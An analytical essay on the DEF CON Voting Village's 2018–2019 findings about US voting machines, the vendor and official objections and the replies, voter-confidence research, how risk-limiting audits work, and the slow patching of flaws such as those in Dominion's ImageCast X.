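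Adults taught the children a common attack called SQL injection. Websites often build database commands from text that visitors type, such as a search term. If a site doesn't keep that text separate from the command, a visitor can type part of a command and the database will carry it out. An 11-year-old boy used SQL injection to change the vote totals on the imitation Florida site in under ten minutes. An 11-year-old girl tripled the number of votes on the site in about 15 minutes.

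Accounts differ on how many children took part. Regan (2018), in *An 11-year-old changed election results on a replica Florida state website* for PBS NewsHour, reported that there were 13 imitation sites and that more than 30 of about 50 children aged 8 to 16 succeeded. The Hill's *11-year-old hacked into a U.S. election website replica in just 10 minutes* gives 39 children aged 6 to 17, six states and 35 successes.

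The organisers encouraged people to think that the sites closely matched the real ones. Before the conference they advertised "exact clones", and Nico Sell, a co-founder of r00tz, told Regan that they were "very accurate replicas". Blaze told him that many were harder to break into than the originals. Some newsrooms did not even call the sites replicas. FOX 35 Orlando's headline, *10-year-old boy hacks into Florida's state election website within 10 minutes*, got both the boy's age and the target wrong, although the story included a denial from Florida officials.

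ProPublica published a detailed correction on 24 August. The organisers had created look-alike sites with built-in flaws, given the children cheat sheets and had adults walk them through the challenges. Josh Franklin, a former election expert at the National Institute of Standards and Technology who had spoken at DEF CON that year, called the sites "fake". He and another expert explained that a state's results site only displays totals. Officials count the votes on separate systems, so changing the website would not change the result.

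Braun replied that critics who questioned the technical details were missing the point. He wanted officials to plan how they would reach voters and reporters if someone falsified a results page on election night. That was a reasonable aim, since a false result could cause a lot of confusion before anyone corrected it. Franklin acknowledged that some real state sites had this kind of flaw, and said the states had known for months and were working on it. The exercise was a good lesson in SQL injection, but the organisers presented it as a test of election security. It could not show how many real sites were vulnerable, because they had put the flaws in themselves.

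Security professionals were among the critics. In *Voting Village at Defcon*, a thread on a security mailing list, Aitel (2018) called the whole thing "a sham", and another contributor asked what replica sites were for if they shared no code with the originals. Noah Praetz, the director of elections in Cook County, Illinois, was milder in an afterword to the organisers' report. He called the headlines overstated and frustrating, and thought the village did better work where election officials had advised it, as with the simulated office. He also credited the village with doing as much as officials had to publicise their need for money.

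In that report, published in September, the organisers called the sites mock-ups and mentioned that the children had received training, but did not mention that the organisers had planted the flaws. The Western Journal added an apology to its story, *An 11-Year-Old Boy Hacked a Simulated State Voting System*, after reading ProPublica's account. Politicians were still repeating the exaggerated version in June 2019, when Tulsi Gabbard, then running for president, told a television audience that a girl of 14 or 15 had hacked "a replica of Florida's election system". In a PolitiFact fact check, *Tulsi Gabbard exaggerates in saying a kid hacked into a replica*, Kertscher (2019) rated this Mostly False.

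### More than 100 machines in 2019

The 2019 village had more than 100 machines. Hursti said in Dark Reading's *Voting Machine Systems New & Old Contain 'Design' Flaws* that participants hacked every system on the first day except one, which had arrived an hour before closing. They hacked that one within an hour the next morning.

The test covered fewer kinds of machine than the number of machines suggests. *DEF CON 27 Voting Machine Hacking Village* (Blaze, Hursti and colleagues, 2019) describes about ten models, and two dozen of the machines were AccuVote OS scanners from a single jurisdiction. The word "hacked" also covered very different results. One group ran Pong on a voting machine, and another played the Nyan Cat animation on an electronic pollbook. Both results prove that the device will run unauthorized software, which is serious, but neither group had to work out how to change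 an election record without anyone noticing.

In the AccuVote OS, an older scanner, participants found undocumented functions that let someone alter the memory card over a network connection without touching the card or breaking a seal. A person who had maintained these scanners and an election official who had encountered the feature both confirmed that it existed. The investigation was still going on when the report came out. An M650 from Washington state, also an older scanner, had different hardware from the village's two supposedly identical units from Oregon. Nobody knew who had made the changes.

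### The ExpressPoll tablet

ES&S introduced the ExpressPoll tablet, a newer kind of electronic pollbook, in 2015. It was an ordinary Toshiba tablet that ran Windows 8.1 and still had the Netflix and Hulu apps installed. It was mounted on a stand with connections for a printer and card reader.

Unlike the older ExpressPoll that had exposed the Shelby County records in 2017, the tablet encrypted its voter data. But it stored the encryption keys in an unprotected file, so anyone who got into the device could read and change the data. The maintenance password was "ESS". Secure Boot, a standard feature that stops a computer from starting with unapproved software, was switched off, so participants could start the tablet from a USB stick and bypass Windows completely.

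The stand had its own USB port, which stayed exposed when the stand was locked and had nowhere to attach a seal. Researchers used the port to print the slip that tells poll workers a voter may vote. An attacker with access to the tablet could also delete voters or change their party registration.

### The AutoMARK and the ImageCast Precinct

In 2019, Blaze and colleagues focused mainly on ballot-marking devices. Election offices had originally bought these for voters with disabilities, but manufacturers had begun to propose them for all voters, which made any weakness in them matter much more.

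The AutoMARK, an ES&S machine used in 28 states in 2018, was an earlier kind of ballot-marking device. Participants removed three screws, plugged in a keyboard and exited the voting program by pressing the Windows key. Two of them found the maintenance password through Google. The code for replacing all the machine's built-in software was "1111". Participants also put the DEF CON logo at the top of the screen and found a setting that made the voting program crash every time, a fault that polling-place volunteers would struggle to diagnose.

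The AutoMARK did display a warning when participants changed the identification numbers of political parties in data left from an earlier election. Blaze and colleagues took this as a sign that the machine checked the data in some way.

The 2019 Voting Village report described ballot-marking devices as a relatively new technology that few independent researchers had studied. That description doesn't fit the AutoMARK well, because its software dated from about 2007 and the EVEREST reviewers had worked with its source code that year.

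The ImageCast Precinct, made by Dominion and used in ten states, combines an optical scanner, a ballot-marking device and a ballot box. Most voters mark a ballot by hand and feed it in, while those who need help can use the screen. Participants found that an internal network connected the scanner and the marking device, which appear from the outside to be separate units in one case, and that the marking device took an active part in processing votes. Blaze and colleagues concluded that an attacker who hacked the marking device could alter votes as the scanner read them.

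This would extend the risk to voters who never used the marking device, including those who filled in their ballots by hand. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the report describes the connection but not anyone using it to change a vote.

Participants showed that they could take over the machine. Seven of them started it with an operating system of their choice and used it to play Pong. They reached the memory card behind a small door by removing a supposedly secure screw with a bit set that cost less than $28. The card held scanned ballots and a configuration file, all unencrypted and unsigned. An attacker who edited that file might make the scanner count marks for one candidate as votes for another, unless another part of the machine detected the change. Someone who picked the single lock on the ballot box could also steal ballots with an ordinary litter picker.

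If an attacker changes only the scanner's count, the hand-marked ballots inside the ImageCast are as useful for a hand count as those left by the M650. Ballots from a marking device are less reliable evidence of voters' choices because the machine prints them. If it prints the wrong candidate and the voter doesn't notice, even a perfect hand count will include the wrong vote.

Blaze and colleagues were especially critical of hybrid machines that let voters choose whether to inspect their ballot. Such a machine could alter just the ballots that voters chose not to inspect, so those who did check would find nothing wrong. They also warned that many errors on the ballot-marking devices required a restart, which could take 15 to 20 minutes. An attacker who caused a few of these errors could create long queues without changing any votes.

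### The DARPA demonstration machine

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, brought a demonstration ballot box to the 2019 village to show how engineers might build more secure hardware. Its experimental processors were designed to stop attackers from exploiting hardware weaknesses through software (DARPA, 2019). The security firm Galois built the voting system. Newman (2019) reported in *Hackers Take on Darpa's $10 Million Voting Machine* that the system came from a $10 million project to develop an open-source voting platform on secure hardware.

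*DARPA's $10 million voting machine couldn't be hacked at Defcon* (Ng, 2019) reported that an unexpected bug kept the prototypes out of hackers' hands for most of the conference. According to CyberScoop, the machine was ready only on Sunday, the last day. Nobody could attack it for two days, so that time provides no evidence of how well it would have resisted. The delay does illustrate a weakness of testing at a conference, where a two-day delay takes up most of the testing time.

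### Paper ballots and audits

Blaze and fellow organisers wrote in 2019 that nobody could yet build a computerised voting device that effectively resisted known and practical forms of tampering, or would be able to in the foreseeable future. They therefore mainly recommended voter-marked paper ballots and routine risk-limiting audits, in which officials hand-check randomly drawn ballots to limit the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. They also wanted states to phase out DREs as quickly as possible, as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had urged the year before.

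A county that properly audits its paper ballots could use a scanner with flaws as serious as the M650's and still find out who won. Flaws are worth fixing anyway, because an audit can't shorten a queue or restore a deleted voter registration.

The organisers feared that without changes the 2020 election would be "insecure, attacked, and ultimately distrusted" (Mother Jones, 2019). More states were adopting paper ballots at the time, but only a few legally required risk-limiting audits.

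## Objections from vendors and election officials, and the replies

Manufacturers and state election officials made most of their case against the Voting Village in letters and statements over a little more than two weeks in August 2018. They argued that the village was unrealistic, helped the country's enemies and frightened voters. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

### The letters of August 2018

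Dominion Voting's *Byte Back on Election Security*, a letter to election officials dated 8 August 2018, was mostly about the company's own security work. It warned customers that DEF CON attendees paid in cash and could stay anonymous, and encouraged them to report any harassment. Dominion said it already had a "community of hackers", meaning test laboratories, state testers, its own experts and security firms that it or its customers had vetted.

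The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), whose members run elections in most states, published a statement the next day. NASS (2018) applauded the aim of finding flaws but objected to a "pseudo environment" that in no way replicated state systems, networks or physical security. It said that most of the machines were no longer in use, and that the mock election office was unrealistic because many states have unique networks and custom-built voter databases.

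ES&S wrote to its customers on the eve of the village, according to a journalist's post in Techdirt's *Voting Machine Vendors, Election Officials Continue To Look Ridiculous*. The Wall Street Journal's *Tensions Flare as Hackers Root Out Flaws in Voting Machines* (McMillan and Volz, 2018) quoted the message. ES&S predicted that hackers would "absolutely" get into some machines because nobody would be guarding them, and warned that unauthorised use of its software violated its licences.

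The organisers were furious. Braun waved the letters on stage and swore at the people who wrote them. Freed reported in *Officials watch hackers pick apart voting machines at Las Vegas conference* that one of the village's leaders called NASS "luddites", with an expletive before the word. By Sunday the organisers were calmer and invited ES&S and other manufacturers to the 2019 village.

On 22 August, two Democrats and two Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Kamala Harris, Mark Warner, Susan Collins and James Lankford) wrote to Tom Burt, the chief executive of ES&S. YubaNet (2018) printed their letter in full. They were "disheartened" that ES&S had dismissed the demonstrations, and they asked Burt three questions:

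- Would ES&S let election agencies arrange independent security tests and share the results with the public?
- Would it supply agencies with systems for testing, at a reasonable cost, before they signed a long contract?
- Would it supply systems to qualified, good-faith researchers, who could also publish their results?

In his reply two days later, Burt answered yes to all three questions but then withdrew much of what he had agreed to (ES&S, 2018). The company would not make public any assessments of vulnerability findings, as the senators had asked. It also would not give equipment or code to "unvetted, anonymous security researchers", although the senators had not asked for that. On supplying systems, Burt pointed to existing federal certification and state tests, and to researchers the company already worked with. The letter did not make it any easier for a university laboratory to buy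 a current machine and publish its findings.

The village asked secretaries of state to sign a statement supporting independent testing. Route Fifty's *Hackers Press Secretaries of State to Support Independent Testing of Voting Machines* reports that the request became public only because NASS emailed reporters about it by mistake. NASS had no position on third-party testing and planned to discuss it over the following months.

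Some officials went to the village in Las Vegas. Alex Padilla, California's secretary of state, spoke there and later wrote an article that Blaze and colleagues reprinted at the front of their 2018 report. He agreed with his fellow secretaries' main objection, that the setting did not precisely reflect real conditions, because nobody leaves a voting machine open on a table for hours on election day. But he thought officials could learn plenty from hackers, and he wanted Congress to pay for better security.

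### Unlimited access

Leslie Reynolds, the executive director of the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), told McMillan and Volz that people could break into any machine if they had open access to it and unlimited time. This is true, and a fair warning about headlines that report only that hackers "got in".

But an attacker needs time for two different jobs. One is learning how the machine works, which may take months and which the attacker can do at home on a second-hand unit. The other is attacking a machine that voters will use, which may take a minute or two, as participants estimated for the M650 ballot scanner. The village imitates the learning reasonably well, but we can use its findings to judge the attack itself only if someone also works out how long the attack would take and who could get close enough to do it.

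The organisers thought even their time limits were realistic. Blaze, Hall and Hursti pointed out that participants in 2017 had 25 hours over three days, while in some places voting equipment spends days in a poll worker's home or garage before an election. In Route Fifty's *Determined hackers will crack voting machines, security researchers say* (2019), Hursti and Blaze argued that most attacks would happen well before election day, for example during the supply of a machine's parts.

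Some attacks don't require touching the voting machine. In 2018 the village held a mock election on an AccuVote TSx between George Washington and Benedict Arnold, and the winner was The Dark Tangent, who wasn't on the ballot. SC Magazine reported that the hackers had programmed the result into the memory cards in advance and made the total match the number of votes cast. According to Blaze and colleagues, the malicious software could travel with the ballot definition. In that case, an attacker would have to compromise a computer at the election office, and locks at the polling place wouldn't prevent the attack. Nobody demonstrated that step, because the village had no election management system to attack.

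The objection holds for an attack that involves dismantling a machine in full view of poll workers, but not for one that takes two minutes or is delivered with the ballot definition. The organisers listed the time, tools and access that a real attacker would need for only some of their findings. Doing so for all of them would have made their case much easier to argue.

### Old machines

NASS said most of the machines were no longer in use. The village replied in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine (*#DEFCON Vote Hacking Village Refute NASS 'Unfair' Claims*) that all but one were still in use. The exception was the WINVote, which the organisers said they had chosen for public demonstrations because nobody voted on it any more.

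The village was right that the models it tested were still in use. Blaze and colleagues listed 10 states that used the AVC Edge, 18 that used the AccuVote TSx and 23 that used the M650, or 31 different states in all. These are the village's own lists, but ES&S also acknowledged that counties were still using the M650.

NASS may have meant the individual units, most of which counties had thrown out. That complaint is weaker but has some merit, because a machine that has sat in a warehouse for five years may have flaws that its maker has since repaired in the field. Chris Wlaschin, the head of systems security at ES&S, said in CyberScoop's *ES&S security lead* that he had seen old hardware from eBay "without the benefit of any updates". The lack of updates probably made no difference to the M650's update flaw, since ES&S defended the scanner by citing physical controls and not any repair.

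Braun also overstated his case when he told Route Fifty that all the machines on display were used in the majority of US states. The three models together were used in a majority of states, but each was used in fewer than 25.

A stronger version of this objection is that flaws in a machine from 2005 are weak evidence about one from 2018. The village couldn't answer it that year because it had few recent machines. The manufacturers could have settled the question by sending some, but chose not to. Later evidence weakened their objection. Princeton CITP describes an independent study that found vulnerabilities in a widely used Dominion ballot-marking device, and calls it the first comprehensive study of a widely deployed US voting machine in more than ten years. The federal cybersecurity agency confirmed the vulnerabilities in June 2022, and Dominion wrote new software in response.

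### Locks, seals and passwords

ES&S told its customers that the hackers would work on machines without trained poll workers, locks, tamper-evident seals or passwords. A tamper-evident seal is a numbered plastic or wire tag that is supposed to break if anyone opens the part it seals. Wlaschin told CyberScoop that every vulnerability had "a compensating control", meaning another safeguard that would stop or reveal the attack.

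Jennifer Morrell, a former deputy head of elections in Arapahoe County, Colorado, had dismissed the 2017 village as a publicity stunt. In *DEFCON26 shows partnerships will win the war* (Morrell, 2018), she describes accepting an invitation the following year and watching hackers open locks and seals in a few seconds, then put them back with no sign of tampering. She and her colleagues had used the same locks and numbered seals on memory card doors and ballot bags.

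The hackers had practised and no poll worker was watching them, so her account is weaker evidence than a controlled test would be. But she had no reason to flatter the village, and she knew what officials buy.

Passwords were also weak on the ExpressPoll 5000 pollbook. Participants found that the password for full control of the device was "password", the administrator's was "pasta", and both were stored unencrypted. Blaze and colleagues also noted a problem with seals that officials replace at each election. An attacker has to swap the storage inside an AVC Edge only once, perhaps in a warehouse between elections, because officials will apply all later seals with the attacker's software already inside.

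The village never tested the full set of safeguards around a machine, such as two-person rules, logs of who had the keys, pre-election tests, and poll workers who notice a stranger behind the scanner. Wlaschin may be right that these would catch most attacks, but he offered no evidence beyond his own assurance. "Every vulnerability" is a very strong claim for a company to make about safeguards that thousands of local offices carry out.

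NASS had a stronger case about the election-night websites, which it rightly said had no connection to the counting equipment. It was less fair about the simulated election office. The village replied that Ohio and Cook County had helped it replicate parts of the real process. The attackers lost, which Morrell gave as one of her reasons for telling people that elections were more secure than in 2016.

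### Foreign intelligence

Burt told the senators that forums open to anonymous hackers might be "a green light for foreign intelligence operatives", and that displaying voting technology there made elections easier to hack. He compared ES&S with defence firms, most of which do not exhibit their products in unsecured rooms.

Matt Blaze replied on Twitter, in a post that Daily Kos' *Voting machine maker ES&S obstructs independent testing of election security* reproduces. He and his colleagues had bought surplus machines on eBay and put them in a room, and he believed that "many of our foreign adversaries already have eBay capability". A foreign intelligence service that wants an M650 can buy one quietly and study it for years without going to DEF CON.

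Voting machines have remained available to buy since then. NPR later reported that a man in Ohio bought a Dominion machine for $7.99 from a Michigan charity shop's website and resold it on eBay. According to the listing, the machine came from the state's most recent elections.

Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, agreed with the village on this point. Its organisers quoted him in *Voting Village at DEF CON Promotes Election Security and Integrity* (2018) as saying that people were going to look for flaws in the machines "whether we do it here publicly or not". His job gave him better information than most people had about what foreign governments were doing.

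Blaze's reply, however, covers access to the machines and not the publication of their flaws. A public report is of little use to a government with its own laboratory, but it might save a lone extremist or a small criminal group months of learning. Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told McMillan and Volz at the village that people should worry about organised criminals as well as Russians. He meant this as a reason to look for flaws, but it is equally a reason to publish them carefully. The organisers accepted this when they withheld the names of the M650's update files.

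The harm from publishing a flaw depends on whether anyone then repairs it. If the manufacturer responds, voters get a safer machine and attackers have only a short time to exploit the flaw. They can keep exploiting it if nobody acts, as happened for eleven years with the M650. Burt treated that risk as an argument for secrecy. It seems to me a stronger argument for repairing flaws, but a county that couldn't afford new scanners could reasonably have felt that the village had made its position worse.

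### Why ES&S avoided this village in particular

Wlaschin had attended DEF CON before he joined ES&S, including while he worked in government. He told CyberScoop that he had seen "serious and valuable" work there and had taken an interest in the villages for network security, medical devices and lock picking. He thought the Voting Village was different because it left old machines exposed on a table to anyone with a toolkit and plenty of time.

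The interviewer then asked why companies in the car and industrial control industries had embraced DEF CON when ES&S would not, even though anonymous strangers also take things apart in the villages for those industries. Wlaschin replied that DEF CON was not the only place to find vulnerabilities, that ES&S already used vetted testers and that it saw no value in adding people whose intentions it didn't know. This explains why ES&S stayed away, but not why the other companies took part, since visitors to their villages are just as anonymous.

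Manufacturers were partly responsible for the difference he did identify, the old and unpatched equipment. A company that brings a current product and its own engineers can explain the safeguards and hear about a flaw straight away. Joyce made a similar point from a friendlier position. CyberScoop reported that he wished the Voting Village could be as collaborative as the car village, to which Tesla had submitted equipment.

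Wlaschin also worried about blackmail. He said he had seen cases in which people found a flaw at a conference and threatened to go to the press unless the company acted within ten days. Asked for an example, he recalled a 2016 demonstration in which hackers infected a thermostat with software that demanded payment from its user. The demonstration showed what criminals could do to a thermostat, but it didn't involve anyone blackmailing a manufacturer.

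He acknowledged that ES&S had no formal way for outsiders to report a flaw and said he would like one. The company later published a disclosure policy.

### Software licences

ES&S accepted that the village had bought its hardware legally but, according to SC Magazine, complained that the organisers had no licence for the software inside. Braun disagreed with this reading of the agreements. The village called the company's statements "vague and unsupportable threats" and took advice from Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, and Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic.

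The Section 1201 exemption protects a researcher who breaks a digital lock, but it has no effect on a contract. The county that first bought the machine had agreed to ES&S's licence, but a person who buys it from a recycler has usually made no agreement with the company. ES&S's position therefore depended on the right to run the software not transferring with the machine when it was sold. A court would have to decide whether that is correct.

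Benton Institute's *The Crisis of Election Security*, which excerpts an article by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes a vendor's vaguely threatening letter warning customers not to give researchers voting-machine software. The letter probably had more effect on counties than on hackers. A county relies on its supplier for repairs, ballot programming and help on election night, so an official considering lending a scanner to the village had good reason to hesitate.

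The four senators thought that uncertainty about contracts and licences was discouraging useful research. They also told Burt that it was harmful to urge the Copyright Office to limit security testing of election systems. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act still worries researchers, and DEF CON Voting Village's *Symposium on Election Security* (2026) includes a half-hour talk on what they need to know about it.

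### Public confidence

Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, thought the hackers were doing important work. But she told McMillan and Volz that she sympathised with officials who feared the village would lower confidence in elections, which was also one of Russia's aims. People who hear only that "even a kid can hack into this", she said, don't get the full story.

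This objection is the most serious, because it would apply even if every finding were accurate. Blaze and colleagues counted almost 2,000 news stories about the village in 2018 and put their combined reach at more than 2.8 billion, a figure that must include many repeat readers.

Experiments give the objection some support. Schneier on Security's *How Cybersecurity Fears Affect Confidence in Voting Systems* (2025) describes a survey of more than 3,000 voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. The researchers showed one group fictional but realistic news reports of a cyberattack on election systems, another group similar reports of an attack on other infrastructure such as the power grid, and a control group something neutral.

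Reports of cyberattacks lowered trust in the election among supporters of both parties, with the largest drop among those whose candidate had lost. Reports of attacks on other infrastructure also lowered trust in the election. Belief in an accurate count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on a digital machine as among those who had voted by mail.

None of the participants saw a story about friendly researchers finding a flaw so that someone could fix it. Such a story might do less damage or more. The power grid result also weakens the argument for not publicizing flaws. If news of a hacked utility makes people doubt their ballots, closing the Voting Village would remove only one of many sources of doubt.

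Officials might hope to repair the damage by telling voters about audits. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 2,000 Americans. The researchers told all of them about a presidential election that a Democrat had won. Some also learned that an audit had confirmed the winner, and some of those learned that the audited count differed from the original by either 0.02% or 1%.

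Mentioning the audit without a figure had no measurable effect. Adding either figure made people slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but not that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. In a second experiment, people compared pairs of counties with different kinds of audit. Publishing the results raised confidence most, and checking a larger share of the ballots also helped. The number of discrepancies found, whether 0, 10 or 100, made no consistent difference, which should reassure officials who are afraid to publish small errors.

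The way officials present an audit may also affect voters' confidence. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, showed Florida voters either their own county's audit report or an interactive website with ballot images from Leon County. They concluded that seeing audit results can raise confidence and that the format matters.

Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an experiment with a real information campaign in Texas during the 2024 election. The campaign did not raise conservative voters' general confidence in elections, although similar messages had worked well in surveys.

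Officials were therefore right to worry about the headlines, and they had no reliable way to undo their effect. The organisers could have reduced the harm without hiding anything, by dropping the line about flipping the Electoral College and describing the children's websites accurately. Hiding real flaws would be a poor way to protect confidence, because voters would be trusting flawed machines and would have good reason to feel deceived when somebody else found the flaws.

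### From a flaw to a wrong result

A flaw in a voting machine means that an attack is possible. To change who won an election, an attacker would also have had to know about the flaw, reach enough machines, move enough votes to cover the margin and escape every later check, and finding the flaw is not evidence that any of this happened.

The best evidence about actual results comes from recounting ballots. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compiles every available audit from that election, covering 856 local governments in 27 states. The audits included more than 6% of all the votes cast for each of the two main presidential candidates, and they shifted the net presidential count by about 0.007%. Many of the machines used that year had known flaws, but the audited counts were still very accurate.

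Anyone who cites the village as proof of a stolen election has therefore left out most of the argument. Tampering still can't be ruled out in counties that held no audit, or on paperless machines.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

An audit can establish who won without showing that the machines are secure. *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, describes one of the simplest methods, a ballot-polling audit, in which officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye. If the outcome is wrong, the audit has a high probability of correcting it, whatever the cause.

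Officials begin by choosing a risk limit, written α. This is the largest chance they will accept that the audit confirms the announced winner when a full hand count would show that someone else won. Suppose they choose 5%. Suppose also that there are two candidates, that every ballot has a valid vote and that the machines reported a result of 55% to 45%. The margin, m, is 10 points, or 0.1. The audit then runs like this:

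1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for the reported winner, multiply the score by 1 + m, which is 1.1. If it is for the loser, multiply by 1 − m, which is 0.9.
3. If the score reaches 1/α, which is 20, stop and confirm the result.
4. Otherwise draw another ballot. If the score never gets there, count every ballot by hand and let that count decide.

If the race was really a tie, each ballot is as likely to multiply the score by 1.1 as by 0.9, so the average multiplier is 1. The probability that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the announced winner actually lost, the probability is even lower.

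When the reported result is correct, the winner's ballots turn up more often than the loser's, and the score rises. If 100 ballots split 55 to 45, the score is only about 1.65. If 600 ballots split 330 to 270, it is just over 20, which is high enough to end the audit.

The average number of ballots is roughly 2 ln(1/α)/m², where ln is the natural logarithm. Each ballot adds about m²/2 to the logarithm of the score, on average, and that logarithm has to reach ln(1/α). With a 5% risk limit, ln(20) is about 3, so the average is about 6/m². Officials who want to finish in one round need a larger sample. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests two to four times the average for roughly a 90% chance of doing so.

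| Reported margin | Average sample | Sample for about a 90% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 1,200 to 2,400 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 4,800 to 9,600 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 120,000 to 240,000 |

The number of votes cast hardly affects the sample size, as long as the sample is a small part of the total, so 600 ballots will do for a large state as well as for a county. Halving the margin, however, quadruples the number of ballots needed. For Florida in 2000, with a margin of 537 votes out of about six million, the formula gives hundreds of millions of ballots, so officials should count every ballot cast.

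The estimate also assumes that the reported margin is about right. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives an example with 50,000 ballots in which the machines report a 70% to 30% split but the true split is 60% to 40%. The reported winner is correct, but the BRAVO method would very probably lead to a full hand count because the ballots don't match the reported shares. A full count is a lot of work to confirm a correct winner, though officials would presumably want to know why each candidate's reported share was off by ten percentage points.

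The two sides did agree on audits. Burt told the senators that ES&S welcomed paper ballots with risk-limiting audits, which the village's organisers also recommended. Colorado had introduced the first statewide audits of this kind. In 2019 its secretary of state, Jena Griswold, said that events like DEF CON served an important role, and her office cited the state's paper records and audits as reasons for confidence (Colorado Secretary of State, 2019).

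All of this depends on the paper ballots. Each ballot has to show what the voter chose, which is less certain when a machine printed it. Officials need a complete list of where the ballots are, so that each one has the same chance of being drawn, and they have to keep the ballots secure from election night until the audit ends. If someone replaces a box of ballots, the audit can confirm the wrong winner. Counties protect ballot boxes and bags with the kind of numbered seals that Morrell saw hackers open and close without leaving a trace, so before drawing any ballots, officials also have to check the custody records and compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted.

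## What became of the findings, 2020 to 2026

An audit can correct a wrong count, but it leaves the flaw in the machine for the next election. Fixing the flaw takes much longer than on a phone or laptop, because most voting machines have no internet connection for downloading updates, and election officials generally can't install new software until it has been tested and approved.

### How a fix reaches a polling place

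A repair normally goes like this:

1. The manufacturer confirms the flaw and writes new software.
2. A federally accredited laboratory tests the changed system, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies it.
3. The state carries out its own tests and approves the new version.
4. Each county finds the money and staff, installs the software machine by machine and tests the equipment before voters use it.

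Federal certification alone can take most of a year. The EAC adopted its current standard, version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, in 2021, but certified no system to it until 7 July 2025, when Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 passed. In a presentation that summer, the EAC (2025) summed up the standard as 1,200 requirements, 6,000 hours and one year.

Updating a voting system is a smaller job than building a new one, but certification is still slow. The EAC's *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026) shows that Hart applied for certification of an update on 7 August 2025. The Commission accepted the application on 20 November and certified the update on 26 June 2026. The process took more than ten months, even though the Commission had certified the existing system only a month before Hart applied. An urgent security patch might well go faster.

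When the EAC (2025) announced the first certification, it warned that states and counties still had to handle state testing, funding, procurement, staff training and public tests before anyone could vote on the machine. Nine months later, in April 2026, Hart InterCivic announced that Texas had become the sixth state to approve it.

The election calendar shortens the time available to fix flaws. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that some jurisdictions bar changes to their election systems for weeks or months before election day, sometimes because state law requires it. Some certification rules "require that no patches be applied for months before an election", so known flaws can stay in systems in use for months or years. These findings appear in The Washington Times' *CISA warnings expose America's election security gaps*, an opinion piece that the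 Trump adviser Peter Navarro carries on his website. The piece is partisan, but its other quotations from the CISA report match those published by Free Speech For People, an advocacy group that rejects Trump's claims about 2020.

Officials have decent reasons for these freezes. A rushed update could break machines across a county a week before people vote, and an update is also a good way to deliver malicious software, as the M650 scanner's Zip disks showed. But because of the freezes, a flaw reported in summer almost always remains unfixed until after the November election.

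The organisers of the August 2024 village were in this position about three months before the presidential election. Nextgov's *Researchers race to document voting machine vulnerabilities ahead of November* reported that they could at best log as many flaws as possible and send them to officials before 5 November. At the pace of Hart's update, the federal stage alone would have taken more than three months. Harri Hursti said the village could send secretaries of state "proof of concept" notes at most. More detail might have shown attackers how to exploit a flaw before anyone could install a repair.

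Hursti also said that the specialists had found flaws first observed in 2007. The approval process might delay a repair for a year or two, but it can't explain a delay of seventeen years. Either the manufacturer never wrote a fix, officials never installed one, or they kept using equipment that nobody was going to repair.

### Nine flaws in the ImageCast X

The best-documented repair effort of these years began with a lawsuit over Georgia's voting system, independently of the village. It concerned Dominion's ImageCast X, a touchscreen ballot-marking device. Village participants had taken apart a different machine, the ImageCast Precinct, in 2019. The computer scientists Alex Halderman and Drew Springall examined a Georgia ImageCast X with the court's permission and reported their findings to CISA.

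In June 2022 CISA published the advisory *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, which describes nine flaws. The machine did not properly check that new software came from a trusted source, so an attacker could install malicious code and perhaps spread it to other machines on removable media. A doctored election definition file could also make the machine run malicious code, so someone who controlled the election management system might spread that code to every machine loaded from it. An attacker could take full control of a device with a forged technician's card, or print any number of ballots with a forged voter's card. Disguised malicious software could pass the machine's own integrity check.

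An attacker could exploit these flaws only with physical access to a machine, access to the election management system or a way to alter files before officials loaded them. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. It was most concerned about barcodes. An ImageCast X can print a voter's choices on the ballot both in words and in a barcode, and the scanner reads the barcode. Malicious software could make the barcode differ from the words, and voters can't read barcodes. CISA therefore advised officials to audit the words on the ballots, and noted that the machine could also print ballots without barcodes.

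The EAC (2022) reviewed the findings and decided not to decertify the ImageCast X, because none of the nine flaws breached the guidelines under which it had certified the machine. This strongly supports the hackers' old complaint that a product can meet every written certification requirement and still be easy to attack. The Commission offered to speed up approval of any patches and said that version 2.0 of the guidelines would require penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system as an attacker would.

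Dominion told CISA that later versions of its software addressed the flaws, but Georgia didn't install them. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger announced in 2023 that the state would wait until after the 2024 presidential election, according to Princeton CITP. His office defended the machines in *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), citing a review that Dominion had commissioned from the research organisation MITRE. The office wrote that "Voting machines do not flip votes," but that statement doesn't answer a report about what an attacker could make the machines do.

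Georgia was still waiting for the update after the 2024 election. *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the secretary of state's office as saying in October 2026 that there had been no significant software updates since 2019. Nobody keeps a central record of which places have installed a given patch, so it is hard to say how typical Georgia is. The number of states affected is also uncertain. CyberScoop's *CISA issues vulnerability advisory for select Dominion voting equipment, urges updates* put it at roughly a dozen, while Reuters later counted Georgia and three others as having used the machine in 2020.

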